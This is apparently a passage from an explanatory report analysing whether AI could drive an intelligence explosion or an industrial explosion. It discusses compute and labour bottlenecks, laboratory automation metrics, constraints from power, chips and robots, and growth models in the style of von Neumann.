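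Extending the formula this far is also risky, because a formula that describes small changes near today's mix of inputs may fail when one of them grows a millionfold. For example, an analyst in a laboratory with today's staff but only pocket calculators could fit the same formula, with equal weights on labour and compute. The analyst would conclude that unlimited computing power could speed up research by a factor of only about 30, which is far too low.

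Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as that happened. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

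They estimated two versions. In the baseline version, the inputs are researchers and raw compute, and s is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. In the other version, the inputs are researchers and experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, and s is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

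The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and companies use six times as much of it per employee. Their spending on compute triples relative to their spending on wages. They are buying far more of an input that became cheaper, which implies that s is about 2.6. Now suppose the largest training run also grows tenfold in the same period. An experiment close to that size then costs five times as much relative to wages, and companies run only 0.6 times as many of them per employee. Relative spending on compute still triples, but companies are now spending more on something that became more expensive because they can't easily do without it, which implies that s is about 0.3.

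The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods that work at a thousandth of full scale reliably work at full scale, raw compute is the right input and AI researchers can find ways to use less of it. If methods often fail when scaled up, companies need near-frontier experiments, which become more expensive as the frontier advances. AI systems that were better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments would loosen this constraint.

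We should not put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for how companies divide their compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of s if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but it would if the true ratio changed.

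Whitfill and Wu find that if s is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require new ideas to become so much easier to find that an unchanging human staff could produce an explosion without AI. They consider this implausible. One objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms raise the effective size of the frontier run and the effective research compute in the same proportion, which leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. This reply is persuasive if useful experiments must keep up with the frontier, but much less so if researchers can learn from experiments on models of a fixed capability.

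### Compute for running AI researchers

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, even when they aren't conducting an experiment. Tadepalli's paper examines this constraint. He separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, people remain the constraint, as described above. Even a very large number of weak AI researchers can't make up for the missing capability. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Greater capability without greater efficiency also fails to make research speed itself up, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and so does less on each.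 The number of AI researchers hardly grows, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires two separate returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate is the growth rate of efficiency, about 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (roughly 2.5-fold), divided by the growth rate of research staff, about 0.86.

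He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the return on capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only the return on efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Since efficiency and chips do the same job in his model, the AI labour that chips can supply is more likely to be the constraint than the tasks AI can't do. The growth rate of efficiency is also the biggest unknown. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

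Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out compute for experiments. His ranking therefore compares only two constraints and does not show that either matters more than a shortage of experiments. A simple adjustment for compute lowers the estimate from 1.07 to 0.80, which is below the threshold. Weighting Ho and Whitfill's growth figures for compute and staff by their shares of spending gives research input growth of about 1.15 a year, and dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by that number gives 0.80.

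The model may also be too pessimistic, because it excludes full automation of research and treats better-than-human judgement only as an efficiency gain. It leaves out the possibility that an AI much better than any person at choosing research directions might need far fewer experiments.

### Training compute and data

Better algorithms may help little without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is lower. If algorithm quality and training compute are both 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise algorithm quality to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until training compute also increases.

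There is some evidence that real algorithms behave partly like this. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues retrained historical model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. A factor of 2.6 over 11 years is growth of about 0.09 a year, and dividing that by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of about 0.1. If scale-independent gains were the right measure, fixed hardware would rule out an explosion.

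But the companies were expanding their computers throughout this period, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for different algorithms. We can't tell from the historical record how many they would find, because no one at the frontier has had to work with fixed compute for long.

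The evidence on data conflicts as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better material for the later stages of training. They also cite Epoch AI research that implies most algorithmic progress has instead let models learn more from the same data. A company can probably gain from filtering web text only once. Building tasks on which models learn by trial and error looks more open-ended, and AI systems could help. AI research would then produce the data it needs, so data would no longer be a fixed limit on it.

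### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a gain in AI capability must increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. A doubling of software efficiency must therefore double research effort, which means that each of the 4.5 points must raise research effort by about 15%.

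The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency increases research effort by 48%, about half the increase the model requires.

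Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also a gain for engineers, and labour is only one part of research effort. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each point is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume a tripling each year, but one of the estimates they list is a tenfold improvement. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1, and a doubling of software efficiency would need to increase research effort by only 39%. The 48% from Anthropic's staff would exceed this. If AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the increase is about 22%, which is too little at either rate of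 software improvement. We can't rule out that the feedback has already passed the threshold, but that would require high estimates of both software progress and AI's effect on productivity.

Their equations offer another check, which assumes that better AI helps research only through the AI labour that companies pay to run. Under the available estimates of how far capability can replace the quantity of that labour, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers before the feedback became strong enough. No company publishes the share it spends this way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting figure.

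Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems. The feedback could then speed up progress in AI research and mathematics but have little effect on work that is harder to check.

### What the laboratories measure

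The companies publish several measures of their own progress, nearly all of which track research activity rather than results. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase wasn't due to agents alone.

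Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Even by OpenAI's account, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, so human attention still limits how many agents a researcher can usefully run.

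OpenAI also says compute is a limit that may matter more as others ease, and an episode in August supports this. After new security rules restricted work on its most capable model, the chips allocated to experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other work, which offset about 85% of the drop. Other experiments had evidently been waiting for compute, though we can't tell from this how valuable they were.

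Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring the share of research that AI can do. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain.

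A rise to 26% in six months is fast, but its direct effect on the pace of research may be modest. If the tasks AI leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute doesn't grow, effort would rise by only about 10%. AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead, so the total effect is probably larger.

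Anthropic does not claim that AI has doubled its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) reports that the company estimates a doubling would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that making the staff about five times faster would be enough. With a labour share of one third and fixed compute, a doubling would require a gain of 2^3, or eightfold. Anthropic's and Redwood's estimates differ mostly because they disagree about how much compute limits research, which Whitfill and Wu could not estimate precisely.

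Other measures are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But engineers may produce more code than they need when it is easy to produce. In April 2026, Mythos Preview also made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons about what to do next in a research project, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This result is perhaps more important, since people were expected to keep their advantage in judgement longest.

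Outside checks on how much AI speeds up AI research are limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be useful, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd judged from public evidence, such as benchmarks and compute prices, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

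### An experiment to find the binding input

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical work on existing data will add little, and they propose experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Some teams would keep their usual resources, some would get more labour, some more compute, and some more of both. If extra compute speeds up a team's work and extra labour doesn't, compute is the binding constraint. If neither helps much alone but the two together help a great deal, a shortage of either one limits the benefit of adding the other.

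The changes would have to be large. In the formula for s with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if s is 0.5 and by 46% if s is 2. Output varies between research teams by more than that gap, so a small trial would probably miss it. A tenfold increase in labour raises output 1.8-fold if s is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if s is 2. A company could not hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give a team ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labour, and the effect of AI labour is also what matters for an intelligence explosion.

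The same set-up could test the other inputs. Since a chip can run either an AI researcher or an experiment, a company could move a tenth of a team's chips from one use to the other and see whether progress speeds up or slows down. To test the role of data, it could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. To test the role of training compute, it could repeat each improvement at several model sizes and check whether the gain disappears in the small models.

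The outcome measured should be the compute that a team's methods need to reach a fixed score, because lines of code and numbers of experiments would rise with extra resources even if nobody discovered anything. Someone would also have to repeat the best results at full scale, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they decide every week whether to ask for more researchers or more compute.

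## How fast can chips, power plants and robots be built?

A company that wants more compute needs processors, memory, a building, electricity and money. People still do most of the work of supplying these, so the pace of today's build-out depends on order backlogs, factory capacity and grid operators. If machines could do all human work, including building more machines, supply might grow much faster, and other limits would constrain it.

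### What a gigawatt of AI needs

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving collected typical costs for a server with eight H100s, an AI chip from 2022. The server costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and networking. It draws about 12 kilowatts and rents for roughly $140,000 a year. A gigawatt can therefore power about 83,000 of these servers, which contain some 670,000 chips and cost $35 billion including buildings, cooling and networking.

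The power plant is much cheaper. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a 9.2-gigawatt project proposed for southern Ohio in February 2026 at a cost of $33 billion, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. In Binder's model, spending on electricity equals only about 3.8% of an AI data centre's revenue. So if power holds back the build-out, it is because companies can't get it soon enough rather than because of its price.

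Finance depends on what customers will pay to rent servers. Binder puts running costs other than labour at about 45% of revenue, which leaves $77,000 a year, enough to repay $425,000 in about five and a half years. If rents fell by a quarter and running costs stayed the same, only $42,000 a year would be left and repayment would take ten years, which may be longer than the chips stay competitive. Finance could then become the binding constraint even if the world had plenty of savings, because lenders would doubt that the servers could earn back their cost.

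Chip and memory production takes longer to expand than a company's budget. Semiconductors make up about half of an AI data centre's capital in Binder's model. Once a new chip factory is built, engineers need a long time to raise the share of chips that work, so *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* adds an extra delay for the industry. AI processors also need very fast memory from separate production lines, so making more processors would not be enough to produce more servers.

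Chips could hold back a larger build-out, but it is unclear for how long. Leading-edge chips need highly specialised machines to print their circuits, and the suppliers of those machines have long supply chains. But chips are a small part of the world's physical capital, so companies could afford to spend far more on expanding production. They could also use less advanced chips for some of the work.

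### Would plentiful power be enough?

Many people in the industry say electricity is now the main limit. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* reports that it has replaced capital, land and network connections as the biggest obstacle for developers. The article draws on an analysis by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment and so benefits from this view. But other evidence also points to a shortage. Quartz (2026) reports that the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, calls data centres the primary reason for tight supply and high prices. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes steep increases in connection requests at PJM and at the Texas and New York grid operators, and says more projects are being told they can't have meaningful capacity when they want it.

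Equipment is scarce too. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives typical waits of two to four years for large gas turbines, and one to three years for piston-engine generators or large transformers. Mitsubishi Power has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, and a shortage of skilled workers and heat-resistant parts makes it hard for the industry to expand production. US regulators have accepted ways to fast-track more than 50 gigawatts of new generation, but fast-tracked projects still have to wait for transformers.

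These reports establish that power is late, but that alone doesn't make it the binding constraint. Suppose a company can obtain enough power next year for 100,000 servers, enough memory for 105,000 and enough processors for 110,000. Power is the binding constraint, but unlimited power would add only 5,000 servers before memory ran short. To measure how much the power shortage matters, an analyst would need to know how many finished servers are waiting for electricity and how many powered buildings are waiting for servers. Neither number can be inferred from long connection queues, especially if developers apply at several sites for the same project.

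Companies can also pay to avoid the wait. An owner loses about $11.7 billion of revenue a year for each gigawatt of servers left idle, or $6.4 billion after running costs, so paying double for a $3.6 billion power plant would be worthwhile if it was ready a year earlier. S&P Global's *Navigating US Data Center Energy Demand* argues that limits on the grid need not leave demand unmet, and that fast sources of power will sell at a premium. Chip efficiency has also improved about 1.3-fold a year, so a site with a fixed power supply could run 2.2 times as much computation after three years if its owner replaced all the chips. Replacing them would ease the power constraint but add to demand for chips.

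Power will probably be the binding constraint at many sites over the next few years, but it is uncertain how much more AI the industry would have without the shortage. The main constraint may also change over time. S&P Global expects the main risk to data-centre supplies to fall between 2027 and 2030, with copper the most exposed because output depends on new mines. It expects PJM's deepest power shortfall between 2030 and 2035.

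### AI in a model of the energy system

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy, land use and the economy, and ran it for the United States as far ahead as 2050. They calculated AI's electricity demand by multiplying the amount of computation by the electricity each unit needs. In their central case, a 1% rise in income increases demand for computation by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in price reduces it by 0.7%.

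If computing never became more efficient, AI data centres would use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity. In Kim and colleagues' scenario of fast efficiency gains, data-centre performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity demand falls so low that they treat the result as a stress test rather than a forecast. With slower gains, the extra demand from rising incomes outweighs the savings much sooner.

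In a workshop version of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), income had a far larger effect on electricity demand than price. Demand stayed within 5% of the central case across the range of price elasticities tested. Raising the income elasticity from the central 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century demand by 146%, and lowering it to 1.6 cut demand by 56%. Both changes are consistent with income growing about 2.5-fold over the run, since raising the elasticity by 1 would multiply demand by 2.5 and lowering it by 0.9 would multiply demand by 0.44. The studies of comparable services that Kim and colleagues cite support elasticities of only 1.6 to 2.0, so even their central case is on the high side.

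The price result is weak evidence about what a large price increase would do. Changing the price elasticity by 0.5 alters demand by 5% if the price has moved by about 10%, so the runs suggest that the price of computation hardly changed in the model. Still, electricity is such a small part of the cost that doubling its price would make computation only about 4% more expensive. At an elasticity of −0.7, demand would fall by less than 3%. A tax on electricity would therefore do little to restrain AI, as Kim and colleagues conclude.

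They also suggest that power could limit the growth of computing once AI is used throughout the economy. Their model can't establish this, because it leaves out local grid limits and assumes ordinary economic growth. If efficiency stays fixed, computing in the model only doubles between 2030 and 2050. If machines did all human work, income and the supply of power plants could both grow much faster than the model allows.

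### When machines can build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why full automation would change economic growth. At present, machines and workers complement each other, so a firm that buys more machines eventually lacks people to run them. In the simplest fully automated economy, machines can replace people in every task, and output is

Y = AK + BL

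where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. If output consists of new machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Since the machines no longer need workers, reinvesting their output makes their number grow exponentially, even if nobody invents anything. If inventions also raise A, growth keeps accelerating.

This result concerns automating production. Trammell and Korinek find that the effect of automating research alone is less certain, because limits on research might still bound growth. So someone who doubts a software intelligence explosion can still expect an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour.

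No real machine copies itself from raw materials, so A has to describe the whole economy. Steel mills need electricity, and power plants need steel. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, and other tables record the equipment each one uses. Suppose the economy consumes nothing and reinvests everything. Its output then has three uses:

x = Mx + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, M gives the inputs they use up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and K now gives the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The growth rate is g. Only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount in fixed proportions, and this is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. It is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

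In a made-up economy with two industries, making 100 machines a year takes 50 machines in factories and another 100 to generate the factories' electricity. Of these 150 machines, 10% wear out each year, so 15 of the 100 new machines are replacements and 85 are additions. The growth rate is therefore 85/150, or 0.57 a year. If new machines start work at once, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years (0.69/0.57).

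If generating the electricity took half as many machines, the full set would be 100 and the growth rate would rise to 0.90. Halving the machines needed in the factories instead would raise the rate only to 0.70. Power limits growth more than the factories do here, but both matter. If electricity needed no machines, the factories would be the only limit and the rate would be 1.9.

### Binder's estimate

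Binder did this calculation with 2017 data for 398 American industries. He counted about $34 trillion of capital: the industries' equipment and buildings, plus public roads, water systems and power utilities. He also accounted for how fast the equipment and buildings wear out and how intensively factories use them. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same, with no new inventions.

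In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time people because it runs almost around the clock. If that work is worth $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. One eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers, but that figure depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

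The table adds one limit at a time. "Round the clock" means factories run as they would in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Limits included | Growth rate at current factory hours | Growth rate round the clock | Doubling time round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
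| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These figures include Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which made the robot and compute industries more realistic and moderately lowered the growth rates. Robot and compute costs still matter. In Binder's own calculation, a tenfold increase in these costs lowers the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years, which is a large change, though growth is still extremely fast. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) nevertheless writes that even a tenfold increase would have no significant impact on growth.

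The result is not specific to American industry. With coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder finds an average rate of 0.54 after excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, also expect AI to direct human workers before factories become fully automated. They estimate that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year.

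In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder also looks for the slowest industries by comparing their payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. Oil and gas extraction has the longest, at 0.11 years, followed by electricity and machine tools at about 0.08. Each of these alone would permit growth many times faster than the economy's maximum growth rate, which is 1.15 a year once Binder removes offices and other capital that only human workers need.

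Energy is the tightest constraint on this fossil-fuelled economy, but making it free would raise the maximum growth rate by only 30%, to about 1.5, where machine tools and steel would hold growth back. Power limits growth much more if the economy runs on today's solar panels, because electricity then has a payback time of 1.6 years and the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48.

### Getting there from today's economy

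Today's economy could not grow this fast right away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery is 1.1% of current US output but 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the two-industry example, suppose only 10 of the 150 machines are in machine factories. Those 10 make 20 new machines a year, while 15 of the 150 wear out. If all 20 new machines go into machine factories, machine-making capacity nearly triples in the first year, but the total number of machines grows by only 5.

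*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models this transition for 71 industries while keeping consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy takes the longest of the essential industries, because the economy already produces so much of it and power plants need a lot of capital. Energy output doubles after 4.3 years at current factory hours, or 2.4 years if factories run round the clock. If half of output is saved and new capital takes six months to become useful, the first doubling with round-the-clock factories also takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3.

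Low investment would delay this growth but not stop it. In a simpler model by Binder, part of the existing economy's output goes to an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the sector receives 13% of national output, and in about twelve years if it receives 0.1%.

An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. If the next doubling took 4.3 years, it would be more than five times as fast, which would be a fast takeoff in output under Davidson's categories. The takeoff would be less sudden if partial automation had already accelerated growth.

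Binder's recent estimates are higher still. In Part 3, he assumes firms can remove offices, build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less capital. Methods from 1947 would support more than twice the growth of those from 2017, because factories have since saved labour by adding machines. His central range for the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is fairly confident about removing offices but much less sure how light equipment could be.

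### Ores, energy and land

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they need more machines for each tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times larger, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. This extra capital would hardly slow growth, because mining is a small part of industry. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed ten times as much capital per tonne, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. A copper shortage could still delay data centres in 2028, because new mines take years to open.

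Oil is a greater problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Binder estimates that switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lower the maximum growth rate to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. The solar figure is probably too high, since four hours of storage does not last through the night.

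Land could slow growth more permanently. Trammell and Korinek add it to their model as a fixed input and assume that it receives 5% of income. Output per machine then falls gradually as machines are added, by about 11% with ten times as many machines and about 29% with a thousand times as many. Without new technology, growth would eventually stop. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by about 20% a year. Before automation, with machines receiving a third of income and a fixed number of workers, the same improvement would raise output by 1.5% a year.

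All of this assumes that the economy can partly replace land with other inputs. Otherwise, land would eventually limit output, however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth's surface receives from the sun. Population, wages and capital grew quickly from 1750, yet the data discussed in *Explosive growth from substitution* show that land rents barely rose. This was probably because coal replaced wood and other energy sources that came from the land.

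### Construction times and permits

A power plant that takes two years to build ties up machines and materials that could have been used to make more machines. The loss is small when the economy grows 3% a year but large when it doubles annually. Binder finds that a two-year delay for buildings would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

Delays matter more as production improves, so at some point faster construction becomes more valuable than better machines. In a simple version of his model, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gT), where a is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years. If a is 1 and T is one year, g is 0.57. Making the machines ten times as productive raises a to 10 but g only to 1.75. With a delay of about five weeks, the same improvement raises g from 0.91 to 5.7.

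A long construction time does not directly set the doubling time, however. The economy can still double every year if mines take three years to build, because builders can start eight times as much mining capacity and have it ready when the economy needs it. They do have to plan ahead and set aside more resources.

Developers can work around slow permits to some extent. If a regulator takes two years over each application, they can apply earlier for larger projects. But if it can approve only ten power plants a year, the number of plants grows by at most ten a year, however fast machines could build them. Binder's faster cases in Part 3 assume no regulatory time, although regulation is one of the main causes of delay on today's grid. He accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion, but expects investment to move to whichever state or country allows it. This is plausible if rival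 governments fear falling behind, but less so if they agree on common limits.

Binder's calculation gives the maximum speed of an automated economy but does not estimate how likely people are to build one. A note on a repost of his interview in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

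### Robots that do not yet work reliably

The calculation also depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output had been doubling every six months from a very small base. Few of the robots could do useful work, so customers mostly bought them for research or marketing, and that demand may not last.

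Manufacturers have promised far more. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and that Agility Robotics has a factory with room to build more than 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière put that factory's actual output at 150 to 500 a year. More factories would not help much while few customers have work the robots can do.

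Binder argues that robots are held back by the lack of a good enough controller, and that better AI would solve this. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, and people have long used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. He expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to provide the controller. The evidence is encouraging but limited. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble boxes, but factories need them to work for months with few mistakes.

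If useful robots arrived, parts would be the next limit. Denain and Rivière identify reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. Doubling the output of only one type would add no robots. Doubling both would allow a million a year, and the supply of a third type of reducer would then limit production.

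Reducer factories can expand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière imagine a huge rise in demand for robots at the end of 2027. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They consider yearly output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people still manage the factories and do the work, so later growth could be faster if robots helped build robots. Binder's transition model reaches a total of about 20 million robots around its fourth year, which is fast but compatible with the upper part of Denain and Rivière's range.

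### Who would want the output?

An economy can keep doubling its production of cars only while people want more cars. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the material living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so production could double more than three times before demand ran short, even if people wanted nothing new. An economy that reinvested half its output could meanwhile double both its production and its consumption every 20 months.

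After that, growth would depend more on what the owners of the machines want. Companies may reinvest to keep their market share, and states may do so for military power. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Competition could keep factories growing long after ordinary consumers have enough, though this would not be the abundance most people hope for.

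Factories and consumption can also grow at different speeds. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need human work. If a 1% increase in machines raises consumption by a third of a percent, doubling the number of machines raises consumption by only 26%. Industry could then grow explosively while most households saw much slower improvement.

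### How hard is a given technology?

Better technology could loosen many of these limits, and forecasts of very rapid change often assume that superhuman AI would supply it within a few years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) objects that researchers have estimated how good AI will be but have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies are to develop. Even a huge number of excellent AI researchers would take longer to invent a spacecraft that travels near the speed of light than a better battery.

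Epoch AI proposes a three-step remedy. Researchers should choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself. They should then state what they assume about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control. Finally, they should estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions would show whether intelligence, time or equipment limits the work.

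Economists already study the effects of advanced AI, but they mostly estimate total output, which is little help in predicting when a specific technology will arrive. Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict distant inventions with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. It admits that it chose its examples for their success, so they show that such analysis can work, but not how often.

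A stronger objection is that people can't model minds far beyond their own. Epoch AI responds by starting with AI that only matches the best human experts. If a billion such systems could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the remaining disagreement would be about which extra abilities might make the difference. This approach gives a lower limit on what advanced AI could do, but no upper limit.

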